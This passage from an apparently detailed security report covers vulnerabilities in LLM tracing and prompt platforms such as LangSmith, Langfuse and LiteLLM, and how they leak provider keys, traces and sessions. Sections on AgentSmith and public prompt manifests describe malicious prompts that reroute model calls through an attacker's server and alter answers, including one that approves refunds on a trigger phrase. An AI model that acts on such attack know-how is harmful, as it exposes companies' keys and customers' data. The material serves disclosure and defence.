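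After that, the customer needs to read the usage and billing logs at the model provider. A thief with a copied key calls the provider directly, so those calls don't appear in Braintrust's traces. Because Braintrust hasn't said when the intrusion began, the safest starting point is the day the customer first stored the key, if the logs go back that far.

Calls to models the customer doesn't use are an obvious warning sign. The customer can also compare the provider's call total with the number of calls Braintrust made. This works best if Braintrust had its own key. If the furniture shop's support agent used the same key, the thief's calls would be mixed in with thousands of real ones.

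Finally, the customer should replace its Braintrust keys. Braintrust's gateway accepts a Braintrust key and calls the model with the stored provider key, so someone with a stolen Braintrust key could keep running models at the customer's expense even after the customer had replaced the provider key. Braintrust does not appear to have reported a leak of Braintrust keys, but replacing them is a sensible precaution while the extent of the intrusion is unknown.

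### Prompts the intruder has already copied

Replacing keys stops an intruder from using them again, but it doesn't protect text the intruder has already copied. If someone copied the furniture shop's traces, the shop could cancel the courier token and change its €80 refund rule, but a fraudster could still use the customer's home address. The shop would also have to work out whose data the traces contained and, depending on the law, inform those people and a regulator.

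To do this, the shop needs to learn from the vendor whether the intruder could reach traces from the compromised account, when the access began and which data reads appear in the vendor's logs. Braintrust has since added an audit log of administrative actions, and customers can also choose to record data reads, but both require its Enterprise plan. A customer would have to turn on read logging before an incident. Even then, the log might miss an intruder who copied the database from inside Braintrust's AWS account without going through the product.

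## Account takeover and broken tenant separation in LangSmith and Langfuse

The intruder at Braintrust was inside the vendor's cloud account. An attacker can also go through the product customers use, by taking over an employee's login or by reaching from one tenant's account into another's. Researchers reported four flaws that allow this in late 2025, two in LangSmith and two in Langfuse. The vendors fixed all four, and there is no public evidence that an attacker used any of them.

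### A link that sent LangSmith logins to an attacker

LangSmith Studio is a page in the LangSmith console where developers run and debug agents. The agent may be on a laptop or a rented server, so Studio needs to know its address. A link to Studio could include that address as a base URL, and the page then sent its requests there, along with the credentials of whoever opened the link.

According to Miggo Security, LangSmith Studio didn't check the server address in a link, so an attacker could write a link to the real LangSmith site that named the attacker's own server. If a logged-in user opened it, the browser loaded the genuine Studio page and sent the user's session token to that server. Advice about spotting fake login pages wouldn't have helped, because the site was real and the user never typed a password.

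LangChain's advisory describes a user clicking a malicious link in an email or chat. Miggo adds that a web page, even a legitimate one with a compromised advert, could load the link in the background, so the user only had to visit the page while logged in to LangSmith.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25750* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reproduces the advisory and gives a severity of 8.5 out of 10. The flaw affected LangSmith's hosted service and self-hosted versions before 0.12.71. Besides the token, the browser sent the user's ID and workspace ID. (A workspace is LangSmith's name for a tenant's separate area.)

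The token expired after five minutes, but a program could download many traces in that time, and an attacker could repeat the trick on the same person. The attacker could also do anything the victim was allowed to do, such as change settings or delete projects. If the victim could create platform keys, the attacker could presumably have created one and kept access after the token expired. A company that suspects such an attack should therefore look for unfamiliar keys as well as unfamiliar logins.

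LangSmith can mask chosen inputs and outputs, but Miggo notes that traces often keep the raw details of tool calls because engineers need them for debugging. Those details can include source code, as well as health or financial data from internal databases. In the furniture shop example, the attacker would get the customer's address and the courier token from the tool calls, even if the shop had masked the chat messages.

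### How LangChain fixed the link

Miggo Security reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. Studio now sends requests only to addresses the user approved in the settings. LangChain's *Self-hosted LangSmith changelog* (2026) dates the self-hosted fix to 20 December. For the hosted service, Miggo's report gives both 15 and 20 December. LangChain published its advisory on 7 January 2026 and said it had found no evidence of exploitation.

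Self-hosters had to upgrade because there was no known workaround. LangChain describes self-hosting as an option for its largest and most security-conscious customers, so some of those customers may have stayed exposed the longest.

MITRE's entry lists 0.12.71 as the fixed version of LangChain's Helm charts. According to Miggo, 0.12.71 is the version of the LangSmith application, and the chart that installs it is version 0.12.33. An administrator who compares their chart version with the entry could mistake a fixed installation for a vulnerable one.

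The new rule interrupted some legitimate work. In a thread on LangChain's forum, *LangSmith Studio can't connect to self-hosted LangGraph server on Railway*, a developer reported that Studio refused to connect to a server that had worked a few days earlier. Another user solved the problem by adding the server to the list of allowed addresses. An attacker could still try to persuade someone to approve a malicious address, but the victim would have to take several deliberate steps instead of clicking once.

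### A leaked service key and an encoded slash

On 30 November 2025, the day before Miggo's report, LangChain received a report about a different part of LangSmith. *Chaining service key leakage and path confusion in LangSmith (Resolved)*, by the researcher 0xn3va, describes how two weaknesses together gave access to other tenants' agents.

LangSmith's internal services identify themselves to one another with *service keys*, signed tokens that expire. Each key identifies the service using it and can also identify a user, a workspace and an organisation. 0xn3va had searched LangChain's published self-hosting software for a way to obtain a key but had found none.

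LangChain then opened a public beta of Agent Builder, a tool for making agents without writing code. 0xn3va built a test agent, chatted with it and inspected the web traffic. One of the server's responses included a service key in the conversation's metadata.

This key was of little use by itself. It contained the IDs of 0xn3va's own user, workspace and organisation, and most of LangSmith's interface returns data only for the workspace in the key. When 0xn3va put different IDs in the request, LangSmith still used the ones in the key.

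A few internal endpoints checked only that the service key was valid, not that the requested data belonged to the key's workspace. LangChain relied on a Google load balancer to keep outsiders away from these endpoints. A routing rule sent any request for an internal path to a server that refused it.

The second weakness let requests bypass this rule. Google's load balancer decodes URL-encoded letters, digits and a few other characters before it applies its rules, but not slashes. A request with an encoded slash therefore didn't match the rule for internal paths, and the load balancer let it through. LangSmith's web framework then decoded the slash and passed the request to the internal endpoint.

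This gap wasn't enough by itself either, because an outsider who got past the load balancer would still have needed a valid service key and couldn't forge one without LangSmith's signing secret. With the leaked key, 0xn3va could read and change agent deployments in any workspace. The first successful request returned other users' projects, along with many secrets for outside services.

0xn3va reports no access to traces. But a deployed agent needs credentials for its tools and usually a provider key for its model, so an attacker could have stolen much the same things as from Braintrust. Write access might also have let the attacker change other companies' running agents.

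LangChain fixed the problem on the day of the report and said it had no evidence of exploitation. Its firewall now blocks the encoded slash, and Agent Builder no longer returns the key. Either change alone would have stopped this attack. LangChain also removed a default that gave keys with an unspecified service name almost unlimited access, which limits the damage if another key leaks.

Another flaw involving service keys was reported ten weeks later. 0xn3va's *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* describes a chain of four weaknesses that let an attacker run an agent as another user. One was that Agent Builder renewed expired service keys without checking their signatures. The attacker needed the victim's user and workspace IDs, and could then use any services the victim had connected, such as Slack or Gmail. LangChain again fixed the flaw on the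 day it was reported, 6 February 2026, and found no evidence of exploitation.

### Permanent account takeover in Langfuse

Langfuse had an account takeover flaw in its single sign-on, which lets people log in with an existing account at a provider such as Google or GitHub. The flaw could give an attacker access for much longer than five minutes.

When a user signs in through Google, Langfuse sends the browser to Google, and Google sends it back with a one-time code. Langfuse should also create a random value at the start and check it at the end, to make sure the same browser did both steps. Snyk's *1 Click, Zero Permission* (2026) explains that this check was off by default because of how Langfuse handled an empty setting. Langfuse uses a login library with safe defaults, which operators can change through an optional setting. If an operator left the setting empty, Langfuse passed the empty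 value to the library, which overwrote the safe default.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker began a sign-on with their own Google account and stopped before the last step. They then had to get a logged-in Langfuse user's browser to load that step. Langfuse received the attacker's Google identity in the user's session and linked it to the user's account. The attacker could then log in as that user through Google. The user stayed logged in and saw no sign of the change.

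The attacker needed an account that the sign-on provider would accept. Anyone can create a Google or GitHub account, whereas a company's own identity system normally admits only its staff.

Snyk describes several ways to make the victim's browser load the last step, including a phishing message, a malicious website and an image link inside a trace. The image link is specific to software that displays other people's text. Anyone who can write to the furniture shop's support agent can put text into a trace, and an engineer with access to the whole project may later open it. If the console loaded the image, the attacker would take over the engineer's account without having to send a suspicious email.

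GCVE's *CVE-2025-65107* (2025), the public entry for this flaw, lists a severity of 6.5. Langfuse tracks the flaw as GHSA-w9pw-c549-5m6w. It affected versions 2.95.0 to 2.95.11, and versions from 3.17.0 until the fix in 3.131.0. The entry has no statement from Langfuse's maintainers on whether anyone exploited the flaw.

The score looks too low because it is based on an attacker who can read data but not change it. Someone who takes over an account can normally do whatever its owner can, including editing prompts. If the harm to integrity were also rated high, the same formula would give 8.1. LangSmith's 8.5 comes from a newer version of the scoring system, so the two published scores aren't directly comparable.

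The entry also suggests setting `AUTH_<PROVIDER>_CHECK` as a workaround, but the setting in Langfuse's code and documentation is `AUTH_<PROVIDER>_CHECKS`, with a final S. An operator who copied the name from the entry would probably have remained exposed.

Langfuse's fix passes the setting to the library only if the operator has given it a value. This prevents new malicious links between accounts, but the published fix doesn't remove existing ones. Operators who ran an affected version should also check their users' linked identities for any they don't recognise.

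### Member lists visible to other organisations

The least serious of the four flaws exposed names and email addresses. Some parts of Langfuse's interface decided what a user could see based on the organisation ID in the user's request, so a logged-in user who supplied another organisation's ID could list its members and the people it had invited.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-64504* (2025) gives this flaw a severity score of 5.0 and states that it did not expose traces, prompts or evaluations. An attacker needed an account on the same Langfuse installation and the other organisation's ID. Langfuse fixed its hosted service on 1 November 2025, but self-hosters had to upgrade to version 2.95.11 or 3.124.1.

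According to the entry, which gives no figures, most self-hosted installations were at less risk because they use single sign-on and have closed the sign-up page, so only colleagues could see the lists. On an installation with open sign-up, Langfuse's default, a stranger could have created the account needed for the attack.

A list of names and addresses is also useful for phishing. Langfuse versions 3.17.0 to 3.124.0 had both flaws, so an attacker could have looked up an organisation's members and then sent them the sign-on link.

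| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What they could reach | Severity | Vendor's finding on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith Studio link | A logged-in user who opened a link or visited a malicious page | Everything the user could, for five minutes at a time | 8.5 | No evidence |
| LangSmith service key and encoded slash | Access to Agent Builder | Agent deployments and their secrets in any workspace | No published score | No evidence |
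| Langfuse single sign-on | A logged-in user whose browser loaded a link | Everything the user could, until someone removed the attacker's identity | 6.5 | None in the public entry |
| Langfuse member lists | An account on the same installation and the organisation's ID | Names and email addresses | 5.0 | No evidence in 30 days of hosted-service logs |

### Why one console login gives access to so much

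These are ordinary web flaws. Developers have long known to check addresses in links, tie a login to the browser that started it, and not trust an ID just because a user sent it. The same mistakes can expose unusually sensitive data in a tracing platform, because even a low-privilege account can read a lot.

A tracing console exists so that people can read traces, and its roles mostly limit what else they can do. For example, LangSmith offers a role for contractors and partners that hides billing, settings and usage but gives them access to the workspace. By contrast, a marketing assistant's account in a shop's website software might only allow them to change banners.

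The original systems' access rules don't apply to data copied into a trace. The furniture shop might let only warehouse staff look up addresses in its order database, but a contractor who grades the support agent's answers can still read those addresses in the console. So can anyone who steals the contractor's session. An attacker can therefore read what customers typed without targeting an administrator.

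This reasoning applies to the two account takeovers. The service-key chain reached more tenants, but what it exposed was agent deployments and their secrets.

Severity scores don't reflect this difference in data. A flaw that lets an attacker read everything in an account gets the same score whether the account holds a few test questions or a year of customer conversations.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" can tell customers

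Vendors can reply that researchers found these flaws, the vendors fixed them, and no customer is known to have been harmed. They deserve credit, since LangChain paid 0xn3va for both reports and fixed the flaws within hours, and both companies invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure* credits researchers with 22 findings, many of them about permissions. One flaw let revoked API keys keep working, and another let members of any role invite people into their organisation. A company that publishes such a list can look less secure than one that publishes nothing, even if it is more careful.

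Langfuse reported no evidence that the member-list flaw had been abused, but it checked only the last 30 days of access logs on its hosted service. The flaw had existed since version 2.70.0, so the check would have missed any earlier abuse.

Attacks using the Studio flaw would have been harder to find in logs. The victim's browser sent a valid token straight to the attacker, whose use of it could look like the same person working from another network. LangChain could search for Studio links with unfamiliar addresses, but developers also used such links for legitimate work.

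On self-hosted installations, only the customer has the logs. The release that fixed the Studio flaw also introduced a private preview of an audit log that self-hosters could use. It covered administrative actions, which probably don't include reading a trace. To investigate earlier activity, most customers would have needed their own web server logs.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds its own assessments to the public entries. It marked exploitation as "none" for the Studio flaw and both Langfuse flaws, but made each assessment within three days of the entry's publication.

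On 21 January 2026, LangChain's changelog listed a fix for an "OAuth account takeover vulnerability" among improvements to the display and the database. The entry omitted the severity, the affected versions, and whether anyone had looked for abuse, so self-hosters who read it would know to upgrade but not whether to check for an intrusion.

Code review can also miss flaws like these for a long time. Snyk's *How Cooked Are We?* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could find the Langfuse sign-on flaw in the source code. The model was given four prompts, each with more hints than the last, and missed the flaw in all three runs of each prompt. It noticed that an operator could turn the check off, but assumed it was on by default. It found the flaw only after follow-up questions, or when a revised version of the most detailed prompt told it to trace the full effect of each finding.

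Snyk warns that this was a small exploration, not a benchmark, and newer models may well do better. Human reviewers and Langfuse's own tools had also missed the flaw. In 2025, the Snyk researcher had seen Depthfirst, Langfuse's AI security review tool, stop at the same point.

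## Flaws that redirect model connections in LangSmith and Langfuse

An attacker can steal a platform's stored provider keys without breaking into the database that holds them. The platform sends each key to a set address, and if an attacker can change that address to one they control, the platform decrypts the key and sends it to them. The LangSmith Studio flaw sent login tokens to an attacker in this way, and the intruder at Comet apparently used the same method to take 29 provider keys.

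The theft is simple because programs usually authenticate to model providers by sending the key in a header of each request, which gives the receiving server a working copy. An example request in Langfuse's documentation takes both the host and the key from the project's settings. Encrypting the key in storage doesn't prevent the theft, and encrypting the connection only stops third parties from reading the key on its way to the attacker.

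Companies have good reasons to change a model connection's address. They may send requests through a gateway, run a model on their own servers, or use a provider such as Mistral that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Vendors therefore can't lock the address, and have to control who can change it and which secrets are sent to the new one.

### AgentSmith: a public prompt with its own model server

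In June 2025 the AI security company Noma Security disclosed a LangSmith flaw it called AgentSmith. LangSmith includes a public library, known as LangChain Hub or Prompt Hub, where anyone can share prompts and agents. An entry could contain model settings as well as text. One setting, Proxy Provider, could send requests to any server that accepted OpenAI's format.

In the attack The Hacker News (2025) describes, the attacker published an agent on the Hub with their own server as the proxy. If a user clicked "Try It" and typed a message, LangSmith sent the message to the attacker's server, along with any documents, images or voice recordings the user had attached. The traffic could also include the user's OpenAI key. If the server passed the request on to OpenAI and returned the reply, the user would see an agent that worked normally.

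Trying the agent once could expose the key and whatever the user had entered. Cloning it into a company's own workspace was worse, because the copy kept the proxy setting and sent all later requests through the same proxy.

The model's replies also passed through the attacker's server, which could change them. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* mentions fraud and wrong automated decisions as possible results. Suppose the furniture shop had cloned a public prompt for sorting refund claims. The attacker's server could return "approve" for any claim that contained a certain phrase and the model's real answer for all others. The trace would show an ordinary model call with a bad answer, and an engineer would probably blame the model.

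Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. LangSmith now warns users who clone an agent with a custom proxy and shows a permanent banner on the agent's description page. Neither company found evidence of exploitation. Noma rated the severity at 8.8, but the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier that public vulnerability catalogues use. Security teams that rely on those catalogues could easily have missed it.

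LangChain said the flaw was limited to public sharing on Prompt Hub and did not affect enterprise deployments or private agents. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes the company as saying that it affected only people who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts". This describes where the flaw was but understates who could have been harmed, because users did not know the prompts they chose were malicious, and a clone in a company's private workspace would have kept the attacker's proxy.

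Thomas Richards of the security company Black Duck, quoted in Security Magazine, advises anyone who used a malicious proxy to replace their keys and check their logs. Companies that cloned public agents before November 2024 should also look at the proxy setting in each copy, since the published accounts of the fix don't mention existing clones.

### Public prompts that applications load while running

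Many applications load their prompts from LangSmith while running, through a function in its Python or JavaScript library, so a warning banner may go unseen. GCVE's *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026), an advisory published on 13 May, describes how that function could let the author of a public prompt influence the application.

The function downloads a manifest file and builds program objects from it. The manifest can set the base URL, headers and model name of the client that calls the model, according to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026). Because these are supported features, the advisory recommends treating prompts as "executable configuration". The OSV entry gives the flaw a severity of 7.1, and another entry in OSV (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-45134.

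An application was exposed if it loaded a public prompt by title and author name without checking the contents, and an untrusted or compromised account had published or changed that prompt. Even if the prompt was harmless when the developer chose it, an attacker could later take over the author's account and publish a new version. Applications that always loaded the latest version would then start using it without a software release.

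This flaw could expose keys that a company never gave to LangSmith. The library runs inside the company's own application, which often reads its provider key from an environment variable. If the manifest pointed the model client to an attacker's server, the application could send the key there, along with the system prompt, retrieved documents and the customer's message.

Two optional settings increased the risk. `include_model=True` let the manifest create more kinds of objects, including ones from partner companies' integrations. In Python, `secrets_from_env=True` let the manifest read the application's environment variables. The advisory warns against using either setting with prompts from outside the organisation.

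Since version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript, the library has refused to load public prompts by default. Python developers must pass `dangerously_pull_public_prompt=True` to load one, and the JavaScript library has an equivalent. The alarming name should lead code reviewers to question its use. LangChain advises setting the flag only after reviewing the prompt, since coming from a trusted author's account doesn't guarantee that a prompt is safe.

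That review covers only the version the developer read. If the application loads the latest version each time, the flag also allows any version the author publishes later. Copying the reviewed prompt into the company's own code is safer.

### Write access to a company's own prompts

The new flag doesn't apply to prompts from the company's own organisation. An intruder with a leaked LangSmith key or a team member's account could still publish a prompt that redirects the application's model requests, and the library would load it without a warning. LangChain leaves it to the customer to protect the keys, manage access and review prompts before they go live.

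This division is reasonable, because the library can't distinguish a colleague's edit from one by an intruder using the colleague's login. But it means a prompt store needs the same protection as the application's code. In many companies, a second engineer has to approve every code change, while a product manager can edit a prompt in the console without anyone's approval. LangChain recommends reviewing prompt edits the same way as code changes.

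An intruder can do damage by changing only a prompt's wording. In Langfuse, applications can request the version of a prompt labelled `production`, and a program can move that label to another version with a single call. Anyone with the Member role can create prompts. If the furniture shop worked this way, an intruder with one member's account could write a version with a refund limit of €8,000 and move the label to it. The shop could restore the old version just as easily, but only after someone noticed the refunds.

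Administrators can prevent this by marking the label as protected. According to Langfuse, members then can't move or delete the label, or delete the prompt. As of September 2026, protected labels were available on some paid plans, including Pro with the Teams add-on.

Protected labels don't stop an intruder who has an administrator's account. They also wouldn't have stopped members from exploiting a Langfuse flaw to obtain the provider keys.

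### A Langfuse provider key sent to a member's server

In May 2026 Langfuse disclosed that a project member could make the software send a stored provider key to an address they chose. The flaw, CVE-2026-41487, affected versions from 3.68.0 up to but not including 3.167.0.

Langfuse stores each provider key in an *LLM connection*, along with settings such as the base URL. When someone changes a connection, Langfuse sends a test request. According to *CVE-2026-41487 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a member could request a new base URL for an existing connection without supplying a key. Langfuse then sent the stored key to the new address with the test request. A member who controlled the server there could read the key in plain text.

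Langfuse's update function for LLM connections did not enforce Langfuse's own permission rules. Langfuse describes members as users who "cannot configure the project", and it allows only administrators and owners to create or delete LLM connections.

OSV's *CVE-2026-41487* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.3. The attack worked over the internet, needed no special conditions and didn't require anyone else to click a link. The score is lower because the attacker needed an account in the project and because GitHub, which assigned the score, rated the loss of confidentiality as low. GitHub also recorded no effect on other systems.

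The last rating is hard to defend because it accounts for the leak of a provider key but not for what a thief can do with the key, whose main use is outside Langfuse. Someone who steals an OpenAI key can run models at the company's expense and may be able to reach files the company has uploaded to OpenAI.

A medium rating is fair, or even too high, for a team of four engineers who all know the provider key already. But a large company may have hundreds of members. Langfuse requires at least the Member role to grade answers, build test datasets or export data from the console. A contractor who only graded replies from the furniture shop's support agent could therefore have taken the shop's provider key.

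Versions from 3.68.0 until 3.131.0 had both this flaw and the single sign-on flaw. On an installation where the single sign-on attack worked, an outsider could have taken over any member's account with a link and then collected the project's provider keys. Neither score reflects this combination.

Operators who ran an affected version may find no trace of an attack in the connection settings. Langfuse sent the key in a test request, so an attacker might not have needed to save the new address, and one who did save it could have restored the old one afterward. Records of outgoing network traffic are more useful because they could show Langfuse contacting an unfamiliar server. Operators who lack these records and can't vouch for every member should replace the keys.

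### Slack messages and webhooks

Platforms also send information to chat services and other programs. Two Langfuse flaws, neither involving a provider key, let attackers choose where this information or the requests carrying it were sent.

Langfuse can post a message in Slack when someone changes a prompt. To set this up, a user approves the connection in Slack. MITRE's *Langfuse Slack OAuth Installation Endpoint Lacks Authentication, Enabling Arbitrary Project Linking* (2026) explains that Langfuse started this process for anyone who supplied a project's ID, without requiring a login or checking whether the person belonged to the project. Langfuse then linked the project to whichever Slack workspace the person had approved.

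An attacker who knew the furniture shop's project ID could replace its Slack connection and potentially receive later changes to its prompts, such as a new refund limit. If the shop hadn't connected Slack, the attacker could link their own workspace in advance, but someone at the shop would later have to choose it for the attack to work, and the console showed the names of the workspace and channel.

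The flaw, CVE-2026-24055, affected versions 3.89.0 to 3.146.0 and has a severity score of 6.3. The score reflects limited harm to integrity and none to confidentiality, even though an attacker might receive prompt changes, according to the entry. CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed on 22 January 2026, the day the entry appeared. Operators who have upgraded should still check which Slack workspace each project is linked to, because fixing the installation process doesn't necessarily remove a link an attacker has already made.

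The other flaw was in *webhooks*, requests that Langfuse sends to a user-chosen address when something happens, such as a change to a prompt. On 25 August 2025, the security company ZAST.AI reported to VulDB (2025), a vulnerability database, that Langfuse 3.88.0 didn't check these addresses properly. A user could enter the address of a system on the internal network, then create a prompt to make Langfuse send a request there. This is *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses.

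Here the attacker exploits the Langfuse server's network access. A firewall may block the attacker's computer from reaching an internal database but allow requests from the server. ZAST.AI's report describes probing and exploiting internal services, though what an attacker could achieve depends on which services accept the server's requests.

NVD's *CVE-2025-9799 Detail* describes the attack as highly complex. *CVE-2025-9799* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity at 2.3 under the newest scoring system and 5.0 under the previous one, and notes that a working exploit is public. The risk was probably greatest on installations with open sign-up.

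Langfuse now rejects webhook URLs that lead to private or reserved network addresses. It checks again when it sends the request, because an attacker can point a domain name at a public server for the first check and then switch it to an internal one. It also checks the destination of each redirect. Langfuse limits webhooks to the two standard web ports and removes login headers when a redirect leads to a different site.

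LLM connections have similar checks on private addresses, but these don't protect a provider key from an attacker on the internet. Most model providers and many gateways have public addresses, so Langfuse allows those addresses, and an attacker can rent a server that has one.

### Asking for the secret again when the address changes

A platform can protect a stored key by requiring users to re-enter it before changing the address it is sent to. This prevents a member or intruder who doesn't know the key from using the platform to learn it, while still letting an administrator who knows it move the connection to a new gateway.

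Langfuse seems to have adopted this rule. *Langfuse SSRF Vulnerability* (2026), an automated summary of the fix for CVE-2026-41487, is subtitled "Missing Secret Key Validation on LLM Base URL Change", which suggests that the fix requires users to supply the key when they change the base URL. Langfuse's *Interface UpsertLlmConnectionRequest* similarly requires programs to include the key whenever they create or update a connection, while the base URL is optional.

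| Flaw | Who could choose the address | What could go there | Severity | Would asking for the secret again have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSmith | Anyone who published a prompt | The user's key, prompts and files | 8.8 | Only for the key, and only if the user refused to enter it |
| Public prompts in LangSmith's library | Anyone who controlled a prompt the application loaded | The application's provider key and model requests | 7.1 | No, because the application supplied the key automatically |
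| Langfuse LLM connections | Any project member | The stored provider key | 5.3 | Yes |
| Langfuse Slack installation | Anyone with a project's ID | Notices of prompt changes | 6.3 | No; Langfuse needed to check the user's login and project |
| Langfuse webhooks | A user who could set a webhook | Requests to internal systems | 2.3 | No; Langfuse needed to restrict the addresses |

These scores also come from different versions of the scoring system.

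The rule is somewhat inconvenient for administrators. Someone who corrects a typo in an address has to find the key or create a new one, since a well-designed console won't display the old one. But companies rarely change these addresses. The rule also protects against an intruder who has stolen an administrator's session, because the intruder wouldn't know the key. A stricter permission check wouldn't help, since the session would give the intruder permission to edit the connection.

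When a connection's address changes, the platform has to ask again for every secret sent with the request. Langfuse lets users add their own headers to a connection, and some gateways expect a second credential there. If a platform asked for the main key again but kept the old headers, it could still send the second credential to the new address.

A Langfuse project can replace a connection shared across its organisation with its own settings under the same name. If the project could change the base URL but keep the organisation's key, a project administrator could send that key to another server. Langfuse's API requires a key for each project connection, which should prevent this.

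Self-hosters can add a second barrier by listing the model hosts Langfuse may contact in `LANGFUSE_LLM_CONNECTION_ALLOWED_HOSTS`. Langfuse then rejects LLM connections to all other hosts, so an attacker who changed a base URL to an unlisted server would receive nothing. It also rejects the providers' default addresses unless the operator lists them.

Applications that load prompts from LangSmith need a different protection, because no one enters a key by hand when they run. Developers can set the model's address in the application's own code and load only the prompt's text from LangSmith. An attacker with write access to the prompts could still change what the agent tells customers, but couldn't use the prompt's model settings to send the provider key elsewhere.

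## Leaks between the application and the trace store

Most of the LangSmith and Langfuse flaws described so far were in the platforms. Before a trace reaches the platform, it passes through a tracing library and sometimes a gateway such as LiteLLM. Data can leak from either one even if nobody breaks into the trace store. Both need a platform key to send traces, and the gateway also holds model provider keys.

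### Langfuse keys in a LiteLLM error

LiteLLM can log different teams' requests to different Langfuse projects, so a team's settings can include the keys to its project. In LiteLLM 1.52.1, an error while the gateway was reading these settings revealed both the public key and the secret key, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-0330 Detail* (2025). NVD warns that the pair can give "full access to the Langfuse project storing all requests".

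Developers can easily leak passwords through error messages. When a program can't read a setting, the quickest way to help the operator is to print the setting in the error message. If the setting contains a password, the password ends up in the message and in any log that keeps the message.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-0330* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, assuming that an attacker can exploit it over the network without logging in. The rating is based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. But someone with full access to a Langfuse project can also rewrite its prompts, and rating the integrity impact as high would raise the score to 9.1.

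GitLab lists all LiteLLM versions up to 1.52.1 as affected. In May 2026, more than a year after the flaw became public, its entry still listed no fix, although LiteLLM had released many newer versions. A scanner that relies on this entry wouldn't flag the newer versions, but the entry doesn't show whether LiteLLM fixed the flaw in them. Operators who ran an affected version should replace the Langfuse keys it held.

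LiteLLM later had a similar problem with its virtual keys, which a gateway issues to its users so that they never handle the provider key. The security company Aikido (2026) reports that, before version 1.80.15, LiteLLM's error response to an expired virtual key contained the whole key. The sender already had the key, but logs and monitoring systems that stored the response could expose it to others. Someone who stole the key could use it if an administrator later reactivated it.

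### Write-only and read-write platform keys

The leaked Langfuse keys were valuable because they could read traces as well as write them. The table compares them with a write-only key.

| What a thief could do | With a write-only key | With a full-access Langfuse key |
|---|---|---|
| Add false traces | Yes | Yes |
| Read traces recorded before the theft | No | Yes |
| Read new traces until someone revokes the key | No | Yes |
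| Change existing traces | Only if the platform accepts updates through the same key | Yes |
| Rewrite prompts that the live application loads | No | Yes |
| Edit model connections | No | Yes |

Suppose the furniture shop has stored a year of support conversations and its platform key appears in an error message. A thief with a write-only key can fill the store with false traces or plant text that an engineer or AI assistant will later read. The shop has to replace the key and find the false records, but its customers' addresses are safe. If the key also allows reading, the thief can download all the conversations from any computer through the platform's normal interface.

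Every application server, gateway and test machine that sends traces needs a platform key, and developers often have copies on their laptops. Far fewer programs need to read traces. If the same key allows both sending and reading, anyone who obtains a copy can read the whole archive.

Some applications need to read data from the platform. If the furniture shop keeps its system prompt in Langfuse, its agent has to download the prompt, so a write-only key wouldn't be enough. The shop would need a second key for prompts, or a single key that can send traces and read prompts but not read traces. Langfuse's customers couldn't choose permissions for project keys until October 2026, so those affected by the LiteLLM flaw in 2025 could hardly have avoided the problem.

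### Provider keys written into spans

A tracing library can also put a secret into the trace store by itself. Aikido (2025) found this in OpenInference's library for DSPy, an open-source framework for building LLM applications. Versions 0.0.1 to 0.1.25 did not mask provider keys in span attributes (the labelled fields of a span). Version 0.1.26 fixed the flaw in July 2025.

Tracing libraries record the settings of a model call, such as the model's name and the maximum length of its reply, because engineers need them to explain an answer. If an application passes its provider key along with these settings, a library that records all of them also records the key. Braintrust's JavaScript library had a similar leak when developers passed a key directly to the Claude Agent SDK.

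A company that decided never to store its provider key on the platform could therefore still have sent it there in its traces. Like the courier token, a key in a trace would lack the extra encryption that Langfuse gives stored provider keys. Anyone who can read the traces, including a thief with a read-write platform key, could look for an OpenAI key by searching for `sk-`, the characters it starts with.

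Aikido rated the risk as low and recommended upgrading, but the upgrade protects only new spans. Old spans still contain the key until someone deletes them, and exports and backups may contain more copies. A team that upgraded without revoking the key would still be exposed.

LangSmith's library had a related gap in its setting for hiding model outputs. When a model streams its reply, the library also records each piece of text as a separate event. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langsmith package* explains that the setting cleared the output field but not these events. An engineer who checked only the output field would have thought the setting worked.

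### A request header that redirected LangSmith traces

In February 2026 LangChain disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-25528, that let outsiders have traces sent to their own servers. The flaw was in *distributed tracing*, which joins the spans of several programs into one trace. When one program calls another, it passes trace details in the request headers so that the second program can add its spans to the same trace.

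One of these headers, `baggage`, can make LangSmith's library send copies of a trace to additional destinations, called replicas. Each replica can have its own address and key. The library accepted these details without checking who had sent them, according to OSV's advisory *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026).

An attacker could add a `baggage` header to an ordinary request to the application, naming their own server as a replica. The application handled the request as usual, and the library then sent the run's inputs, outputs and metadata to the attacker's server.

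The attacker only had to reach an application endpoint that read tracing headers from incoming requests, and didn't need a LangSmith account or key. The endpoint could read the headers automatically with LangSmith's `TracingMiddleware` or through the developer's own code. The attack would fail if the furniture shop's web server passed chat messages to the agent in a new request without the visitor's headers.

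This attack gave the attacker traces of their own requests, so it revealed much less than a stolen read-write key would. But those traces could contain far more than the chat window showed. An attacker who complained to the furniture shop about a broken table would receive the system prompt with its €80 rule, the page from the internal handbook and the courier token. They could also ask questions that made the agent fetch other documents, and the trace would contain the text of those documents even if the agent refused to repeat it.

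The advisory rates the flaw as moderate and the loss of confidentiality as low. That seems fair if a trace holds only what the attacker already knows, but not if it contains a working token. The attacker could also name an internal address as the replica and make the application's server send a request there, which is a form of SSRF.

The flaw affected the Python library from version 0.4.10 and the JavaScript library from 0.3.41. NVD's *CVE-2026-25528 Detail* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 0.6.3 for Python and 0.4.6 for JavaScript. The library now accepts only approved fields for a replica and discards addresses and credentials. Teams that couldn't upgrade at once could remove the `baggage` header from outside requests.

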